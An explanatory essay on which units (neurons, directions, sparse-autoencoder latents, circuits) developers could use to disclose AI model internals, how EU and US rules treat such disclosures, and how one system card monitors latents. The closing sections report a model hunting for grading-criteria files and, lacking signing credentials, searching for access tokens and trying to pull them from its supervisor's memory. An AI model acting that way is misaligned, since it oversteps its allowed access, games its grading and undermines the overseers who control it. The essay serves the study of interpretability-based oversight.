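# Units of analysis for disclosing the internal features of AI models

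## Neurons, features and circuits, and why a disclosure needs a unit

In the study of neural networks, a unit of analysis is the part of a network that a researcher singles out, counts and names. Today's AI models, including the language models behind chat assistants, are neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic using numbers set by training. Developers design the training, but they do not write the procedures that the finished model runs, and mostly they cannot determine those procedures afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these procedures from the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field's results, including a pattern of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or suppress to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request.

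A regulator may want developers to disclose findings of this kind. But it would learn very little from a developer who reports forty internal features related to deception until both agree on what counts as one feature and where to look for it. Researchers have at least six candidate units: the neuron, the direction, the latent, the subspace, the circuit and the parameter component. The model's architecture determines some of these, and the researcher's method determines the rest.

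### Layers, activations and neurons

A network is made up of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The numbers a layer puts out are its activations, and they change with every input to the model. The weights are the numbers by which the layer multiplies what comes in. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. If a layer has *n* activations, one can picture them as an arrow in an *n*-dimensional space, called the activation space.

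Language models use a design called the transformer. For each word or piece of a word in the text, a running list of numbers, the residual stream, passes through the model, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

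Here *h* is the residual stream, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed offsets. $W_1$ makes the list longer, and $W_2$ returns it to its original length. Between these two steps, σ acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron is one of the numbers in that stretched middle list. The architecture fixes which neurons exist, and a neuron's name gives its location. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discusses neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and anyone who has the same model can find it as number 55 in layer 4e.

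Having an address doesn't make a number worth studying. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why with a thought experiment. One could scramble the list of numbers that represents a word with a reversible linear transformation, then build the reverse transformation into the weights that follow. The model would behave exactly as before, but every entry in the list would mean something else. This works in the residual stream but not in the middle of an MLP, where σ acts on each entry separately and so distinguishes individual entries from mixtures of them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for layers that have one.

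Attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and whole layers can also be identified by their position in the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) finds neither a good substitute, because single heads also mix several functions and some representations appear to span more than one layer.

### Why neurons fell short

Neuron 4e:55 responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. Olah and colleagues looked for a visual property that all of these share and found none. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each appearing separately. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them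 stands for 25 possible relations. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation, which predates the term, to work on vision models by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, who found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

Olah and colleagues also found that InceptionV1 mixes features it had represented separately in an earlier layer. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and its weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This saves a neuron, and a later layer can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. The researchers named this superposition.

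In the same essay, Olah and colleagues proposed a replacement for the neuron: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks", with each feature corresponding to a direction in a layer's activation space. Much later work started from this claim, which was one of three that the essay labelled deliberately speculative. They were modelled on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, the third of which, on how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may fail.

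The smallest case of superposition fits on a page. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks that squeeze a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is an arrow representing one feature. Elhage and colleagues report that when a model has two neurons to hold three equally important and rarely present features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If the arrow for feature A lies along the axis of neuron 1, the arrows for A, B and C are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table gives each neuron's reading when one feature is present at full strength, for this position and for the same triangle turned by 30 degrees.

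| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, turned | Neuron 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

In the first position, neuron 1 goes up for A and down for both B and C, while neuron 2 does not respond to A and moves in opposite directions for B and C. In the second, neuron 2 gives the same reading for A and B, so it cannot be used alone to tell them apart. The toy model works equally well in both positions because σ does not act on its middle list. By the strict usage above, the two entries in that list are not neurons. A real MLP layer does favour the axes, but three features still cannot each have their own axis if there are only two.

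The model can still recover the features. If A is present alone and *b* is zero, multiplying *h* by the three arrows gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the negative ones, which leaves exactly A. If A and B are present together, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features come back at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and nothing comes back. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension each feature gets by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of the squared overlaps of all arrows with its direction. For the triangle, that is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension each, which adds up to the two dimensions available.

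A space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so larger layers have room for far more directions.

How far this carries over to large models is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for every feature, and they mention recent studies that find the expanded middle layer of an MLP more interpretable than its reputation suggests. It is well established that many neurons respond to unrelated things, but less clear why. The reason matters here because researchers who search for a longer list of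 features behind the neurons are assuming that such a list exists.

### Directions, features and latents

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is a special case, with all the weight on one entry. A layer has infinitely many directions, and the architecture doesn't single one out, so researchers need a method for choosing. One simple method subtracts the numbers that represent "man" from those that represent "woman" and takes the difference as a gender direction. Specifying a direction requires giving the model, the layer and the *n* weights, one for each neuron. The label "gender" is not part of that specification.

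"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", which seem to be made of features rather than to be features. It could be a property that humans understand, but this would exclude anything a protein-folding model may have learned that chemists have not. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer the third definition, though they admit that it is slightly circular. It is also awkward for a disclosure because it refers to a network that nobody has trained. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. This definition allows curved shapes as well as straight directions. It also allows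 several features for one concept, so a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal. Sharkey and colleagues think no satisfying formal definition exists.

What a researcher can actually put on the table is a latent, and the usual way to get one is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer of the model as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in three lines. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** of *n* numbers into *m* latent activations:

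$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

The function σ makes sure that none is negative and that most are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent owns one column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, and its activation sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

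$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The third appears only in some designs, for instance to revive latents that never activate. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

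In the triangle above, an SAE with three latents could learn the three arrows and represent every single feature exactly, but an SAE with two could not. The loss does not reveal that the number should be three, so the researcher has to choose the dictionary size, *m*. Leask and colleagues use eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. A latent's name is therefore its number in a particular dictionary, and the number means nothing without that dictionary. People, or increasingly other language models, add a description after reading the texts on which the latent is most active.

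The rewriting also fails to capture everything in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Comparing two dictionaries takes a matching rule, a test for whether a latent in one is the same as a latent in the other. The common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions **u** and **v**:

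$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposites. Leask and colleagues compare each latent in one dictionary with every latent in the other, and count it as new if its highest cosine similarity is below a cut-off. They used exploratory analysis to set the cut-off at 0.7 (about 46 degrees) for GPT-2 and 0.4 (about 66 degrees) for Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models.

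In two dimensions, two random arrows lie within 46 degrees of each other a quarter of the time. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small they almost never do, so a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees, is strong evidence that two latents are related, though it doesn't prove they are the same. Suppose a larger dictionary for the triangle includes a latent for "A and B together", which points midway between the two arrows. Its cosine with each is 0.5, so it counts as a new unit at a cut-off of 0.7 but matches both A and B at 0.4. The rule also compares only decoder directions, not which inputs activate the latent.

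### Subspaces, circuits and pieces of the weights

Some representations need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a cluster of latents in GPT-2 together traces out a circle, with the names of the weekdays in order around it. A circle needs a plane, so no single direction in the plane is "the weekday feature". The suitable unit is then a subspace, the set of all directions that one can make by combining a given few. As with a direction, a method picks it out. Listing directions is an awkward way to name a plane, because infinitely many pairs of them span the same one. The projection matrix, the table of numbers that maps any activation vector to the closest point on the plane, is the same for every such pair. Two analyses can therefore find the same subspace even if they have no latents in common.

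Neurons, directions and subspaces describe what a model represents at one place, while a circuit describes how the model computes later representations from earlier ones. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are features or components such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry information between them. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues could read such a circuit from the weights. A curve-detecting neuron receives positive weights, arranged in the shape of the curve, from earlier neurons that detect short curved segments in the matching orientation, and negative weights from those that detect the opposite orientation.

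Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circuit research. One looks for a minimal set of heads and layers that can reproduce a capability across a whole dataset. The other traces how features interact to produce the answer to a single query, usually with latents as nodes. The architecture defines the parts in the first kind, but in both, which parts are included in the circuit depends on the researcher's method and choice of examples. Specifying a circuit therefore requires giving the behaviour and the data as well as the nodes and edges. If the nodes are latents, any doubts about them also apply to the circuit.

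The parameter component comes from Sharkey and colleagues' objection that dictionary learning splits the activations going into and out of a model's mechanisms but leaves the mechanisms themselves, which are in the weights, undivided. To find parameter components, a method splits the weights into several tables of numbers that add up to the original, and each table is one component. There are endless ways to write any table as a sum, just as 7 is 3 + 4 and also 5 + 2, so the method's other criteria largely determine which components it finds. One identifies a component by giving its number in the resulting set or by writing out its table.

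### Canonical units

Much of this work reflects a hope that one of the candidate units will prove to be the right one. Leask and colleagues say that such a set of units would have to be canonical, which means unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if it is the only such set, with no variants, complete if it leaves out nothing needed to explain the network, and atomic if none of its units divides into smaller ones.

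Leask and colleagues illustrate the last property with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for every combination, and would use only one. The second solution has a lower loss because it switches on fewer latents per input, even though "blue square" is plainly made of "blue" and "square". Pressure towards sparsity can therefore work against the search for atoms. From their experiments with dictionaries of several sizes, they conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist.

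### What a disclosure needs of a unit

Researchers want canonical units so that they can explain a network, while a regulator or an auditor wants to check what the developer has reported and act on it. Checking and acting on a report requires units that another party can find again, count, and compare across models and versions, and whose names are supported by evidence.

An auditor can find a unit again in two ways. The easier way is to look up its numbered entry, using the model version, layer and dictionary that the developer supplies. Good records are enough to locate the entry, even if the unit is a direction picked at random. The harder way is to train a new dictionary and check whether a matching latent appears. This is closer to testing for uniqueness, but it is a weaker test, because the reported unit may reappear reliably while the rest of the dictionary changes from run to run.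 Either way, the auditor needs access to the model's activations, which the records do not provide.

Neurons are easy to count, but the number of latents depends on the dictionary size and the matching rule. In the coloured shapes example, the same model has six units or nine. A canonical set of units would resolve this, but so would a convention. If two developers use the same method at the same dictionary size, their counts are comparable, even if neither count is the true one.

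Canonical units would help less with comparing models, because a set of units could be unique, complete and atomic for one model and have no counterpart in another. Addresses do not carry over between separately trained models, because swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the numbering but not what the model computes. Comparison therefore depends on whether different models form similar units. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image models of different designs, but called their evidence anecdotal. Barez and colleagues, drawing on later evidence, see support for the view that models share recurring computational patterns, but less support for the stronger view that their internal representations converge.

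Readers of a disclosure are most likely to be misled by a unit's name, since few will look past a word like "deception" to the numbers behind it. Whether a unit is canonical has no bearing on whether its name is accurate. An atomic unit may correspond to nothing people have a word for. Leask and colleagues show that a latent for "Einstein" can be divided into parts that include "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", but the label "Einstein" may still be accurate. A name has to be justified by testing. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors detect curves. They drew synthetic curves at many angles, rotated real images until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour started, and built a copy by setting weights by hand, based on their own understanding, to see whether it behaved like the original. Few labels on latents have been tested nearly as thoroughly.

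The dictionary's completeness matters least when the developer reports only what it found, because a true statement about one latent stays true however many others the dictionary missed. But if the developer reports an absence, such as looking for a representation of some dangerous skill and finding none, completeness matters a great deal, because the representation may lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't capture.

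## What the rules ask for about a model's inside

Lawmakers have written very little about the internals of AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires extensive documentation, and California and New York require large developers to publish how they handle the most severe risks. But none of these laws specifies a unit for reporting what a developer has found in a model's activations or weights. The only internal part they count or define is the single parameter or weight.

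The laws specify who receives each piece of information, which affects how much the recipient can check. A member of the public can usually read only the developer's own description of a finding. A regulator can demand documents, and an auditor may be able to examine the model.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the heaviest documentation duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and may be built into many systems. The Act calls companies that develop systems or models and put them on the market "providers". Providers have additional duties if their general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than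 $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), whose recitals cite delays in technical standards and national preparations. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

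| Provision | What it covers | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | High-risk systems | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Annex IV | High-risk systems | National authorities and assessment bodies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Annex XI, section 1 | General-purpose models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
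| Annex XI, section 2 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
| Annex XII | General-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own systems | August 2025 |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of the five provisions mentions neurons, circuits or any method of analysing a model's internals. Annex IV uses the word "features", but there it means the external features of a physical product, which the provider must show in photographs or illustrations.

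The European Commission's *Article 13* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must also describe, where applicable, any technical means the system has to help explain its output. For example, an employer that uses a ranking program needs to know what a score of 62 means and when not to rely on it. The provider can usually explain this without studying the model's activations. It could also use latents to explain a score, but the article neither requires nor forbids this.

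The documentation for authorities goes a little further. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The second requirement suits a simple scoring formula. If a lender scores applicants by multiplying their years in their current job by 3 and subtracting 5 for each missed payment, the formula has two parameters, and one sentence can explain the relevance of both.

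Annex XI uses the same phrase for general-purpose models, shortly after requiring the provider to state how many parameters the model has. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can explain the relevance of each. A provider could list parameter components, write a paragraph about the model's main design settings, or decide that the phrase does not apply, since Annex XI adds "as applicable". The wording gives the AI Office little basis for rejecting any of these responses.

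Both annexes also call for an explanation of how "software components" feed into each other. This probably refers to separate programs, such as a language model, a search tool and a filter that checks the answers, though it could also describe a circuit.

Internal findings are more likely to reach the AI Office as evaluation results. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to document their testing and evaluation results. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers can do all of this without examining a model's activations. But if a provider used a latent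 to check, for example, whether the model had detected that it was being tested, the method and the result would seem to belong in the documentation, though the provider would still decide what to count and what to call it.

The Commission could make these requirements more precise without a new law. Article 53 empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops. It can also set measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", and the article singles out training computation and energy consumption. Engineers have accepted units for both, operations and kilowatt-hours. Features have no accepted unit, so the Commission would have to choose a convention.

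Article 53 exempts providers from supplying this documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture, unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can study the internals of such a model, but the provider has no duty to report what it finds there.

### The Code of Practice

Until a European standard is available, providers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The current code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

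The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) deals with the documentation that the Act requires for every general-purpose model. Signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The form covers the architecture in general terms, the main design choices and the total number of parameters, to at least two significant figures. A signatory could complete it accurately without having analysed the model's internals.

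Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter sets out the additional documentation for models with systemic risk. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and the safety measures applied, and must give these to the AI Office on request. They must also send the AI Office a Model Report about each new model, covering its capabilities and tendencies, the evaluations, and the signatory's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

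The Model Report must include random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations, so that readers can judge the results for themselves. This helps guard against selective examples. The equivalent for a latent would be a random sample of the texts that activate it, including those that do not fit its label, but the Code does not spell this out.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes model evaluations as "a range of methods used in assessing systemic risks of models", which is broad enough to include internal analysis. Its examples mostly test what a model does, and include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) and simulations. Signatories must also make their evaluations reproducible. A developer could probably meet that condition for a latent by letting someone else run the same dictionary on the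 same texts, without anyone having to train a new one.

The evaluation appendix requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's full capabilities and to minimise deception by the model during the evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The examples are practical, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. Internal evidence could be especially valuable here, because if a model conceals an ability, its answers are misleading, and an analysis of its activations might reveal the ability.

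The Code could come to require such an analysis without any change to its text. Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If researchers came to regard internal analysis as the best way to detect concealed abilities, signatories might have to use it. This would determine only the kind of method, and each signatory would still choose its own dictionary size.

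In many cases, signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access. After release, signatories may provide this access through an online interface, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by letting evaluators download the weights. Which access is adequate depends on the evaluation method. An interface that returns only text is enough to run a benchmark but not to check a claim about a latent.

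### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most compute-intensive models. It followed SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish reports on their models' capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments and outside evaluations, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

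SB 53 defines only one internal part of a model, the "model weight", and uses the term much as researchers do. For security, developers must protect their unreleased weights and report certain thefts, but they do not have to explain what any of the weights do.

SB 53 also covers deception by a model, but it defines the reportable event by the model's conduct. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An active latent labeled "deception" would not meet this definition unless the model had also behaved this way. The state therefore doesn't have to decide what a deception feature is, but a developer could find worrying internal signs and have no incident to report.

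Another provision of SB 53 could apply to the names developers give their findings. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that the danger had passed because it had removed a model's "bioweapons feature", but its own tests showed that the model still had the ability, the announcement could be unlawful, whichever unit the developer meant by "feature". The exception would probably cover a developer that honestly gave a latent a poor label.

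New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, imposes duties broadly similar to those in the Californian law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. For a finding about a latent, that record would have had to include at least the layer, the dictionary and the texts used. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

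### Public, regulator and auditor

The public receives the least information. Article 53 requires providers to publish only a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Code, signatories publish a shortened version of the Model Report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 requires more publication but lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If a developer publishes the name of a latent but not its dictionary, readers cannot locate the latent or test its label. They can still compare the developer's statements about the latent with later ones, and outside researchers can challenge those statements if the weights are public.

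A regulator can ask for the missing details. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, which must keep trade secrets confidential. This confidentiality duty removes one of the main reasons for withholding a dictionary. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to a model. Shortly before that date, the Commission adopted procedural rules for such cases in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can use documents alone to check whether a provider's account is consistent and complete, but it would need to run the model to check whether a latent responds to what its label suggests.

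The AI Act provides for this kind of inspection most clearly in Annex VII, which covers the assessment of high-risk systems by a notified body. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to check whether products comply with EU rules. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests, and must run tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only if it gives reasons for the request and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

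With that access, a notified body could record activations and train its own dictionary. It would not automatically receive the provider's dictionary, which is a separate network outside the system under assessment, but could request it as further evidence. The provision has a narrow reach because providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, and the procedure does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

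Similarly, if a state audit compares a developer's conduct with its published framework, the framework determines how much the auditor can test. An auditor can check almost nothing about a promise to "use interpretability where appropriate", but can easily check a promise to run a particular dictionary on a particular set of texts before each release, even if experts disagree about whether that dictionary contains the right units.

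### Explanations for the person affected

Two older duties define disclosure by what the reader needs, so they avoid the problem of choosing units inside the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over certain fully automated decisions about them. Under Article 15, a person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

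The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

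By the same reasoning, even an accurate list of latents with their decoder directions would hardly satisfy the GDPR, but a statement such as "with two fewer missed payments, you would have received the contract" might. The unit of this explanation is a change in the input, which a person can understand and an authority can check by running the assessment again. The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secret protection must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

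In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

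The commentary allows lenders to select the reasons in different ways. A lender may compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The choice can change the main reason, as these invented figures show.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 38 |
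| Payment history | 15 | 27 | 29 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 14 | 16 |

The applicant scores 12 points lower on payment history and 10 points lower on income than applicants who just passed, so payment history is the largest gap. When the comparison is with all applicants, income is the largest gap at 18 points, and payment history is next at 14. Both methods are acceptable, and a lender that gives two reasons will name the same two either way.

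Regulation B can work despite this disagreement because the lender's scoring system already has a list of factors, each with a meaning the applicant can recognise. A language model's activations have no such list. A regulator also learns little about a general-purpose model from an explanation in terms of inputs. Lenders and credit agencies have to explain one past decision, but the regulator is usually worried about what the model may do on inputs nobody has tried.

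### What the developer decides

Suppose a developer tests a model before release and finds that its activations change when the model detects that it is being tested. The developer could report the change as one direction, as twelve latents from a small dictionary, as sixty from a larger one, or as a circuit that includes some of those latents. Any of these descriptions could go into the evaluation results under the AI Act or a risk summary under SB 53.

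A rise from twelve latents one year to sixty the next might therefore not reflect any change in the model. A detailed description of the evaluation should include the dictionary size, and the AI Office can ask for it, but a public summary can leave it out.

The developer also has some control over whether the finding counts as an evaluation result. If its safety team found the latents while deciding whether to release the model, the latents fairly clearly belong in the documentation. If its researchers found the same latents in an exploratory project a month later, the developer could argue that it had not been evaluating the model and so had nothing to report.

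## What developers report about their models' internals

Developers usually release a new AI model with a system card or model card, which describes the model's abilities, behaviour in tests and safeguards. Some also publish risk or safety reports. The law leaves the choice of unit to developers, so these documents show what developers choose to count and name.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview devotes about thirty pages to the model's internals. The company's researchers use latents, several kinds of direction, and sentences written by a second model as units of analysis, and they often apply more than one to the same episode.

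### The units in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It calls the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary "features", though they are latents with labels such as "security bypass".

Anthropic chose some of the labels before it identified the latents. To monitor the model during training, it started from a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for the concepts, and the researchers used the pairs to identify matching latents. They then added other latents they had noticed in individual transcripts. Searching with contrasting pairs can return a best match even if the dictionary contains no good one, so a reader would want to know how well each latent separated its pairs.

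Other units in the card are directions found without a dictionary. For an emotion vector, the researchers record activations while the model reads stories about characters who feel that emotion. For a persona vector, they compare activations on text from models told to act with different personalities. They find other directions by subtracting activations on matched prompts, such as prompts in which an agent does or does not recognise that it is being tested. Another developer could use these methods on its own model, although different stories and prompts would give somewhat different directions.

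The last unit is a plain-language summary of the activations at a single token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to write these summaries and calls this tool an activation verbalizer. Anthropic warns that the summaries can contain made-up details. The researchers treat a concept as present if it appears consistently in the summaries, especially across several tokens.

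To monitor the latents, the researchers sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each latent's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. At this threshold, if a developer watched 100 latents that fired independently, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged falsely at least once. Real latents overlap, so the true share would be lower, but the number of flags still depends on how many latents the developer watches.

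Anthropic used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups, discarded groups where a latent had fired for an ordinary reason (such as the model reading about the concept), and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired as the model searched for files that held the grading criteria for its task. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model planned to empty them instead. Anthropic presents these as a few of many examples. They show that researchers can use latents to find incidents worth reading, but they don't show how often the same latents fire when nothing is wrong.

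### One finding, step by step

One example in the card concerns a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code". A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it had no signing credentials, and the user replied that it had done so before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials in its sandbox (the closed-off environment it was working in), and finally tried to extract tokens from the live memory of the process supervising it.

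Anthropic examined the latents that were active during the session. The "unsafe and risky code" latent fired periodically throughout and peaked when the model suggested two low-level tools for reading the supervisor's memory. The verbalizer's summaries were consistent with this, and one described the step as risky. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it knew the actions were wrong.

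They then tested whether the latent affected the behaviour. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream *h* at every token:

$$h' = h + s\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Here *d* is the latent's decoder direction, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the residual stream vector at the chosen layer, and *s* is the steering strength, which can be negative. The researchers had the steered model continue the transcript repeatedly, and a language model judged whether the steered model kept looking for credentials.

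With a negative *s*, the model did not consider searching the memory and went about the task by ordinary means. A positive *s* also reduced searching, even at moderate strengths, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic reports, without showing the data, that in some other settings moderate positive steering increased the bad behaviour, while higher strengths led mostly to refusals.

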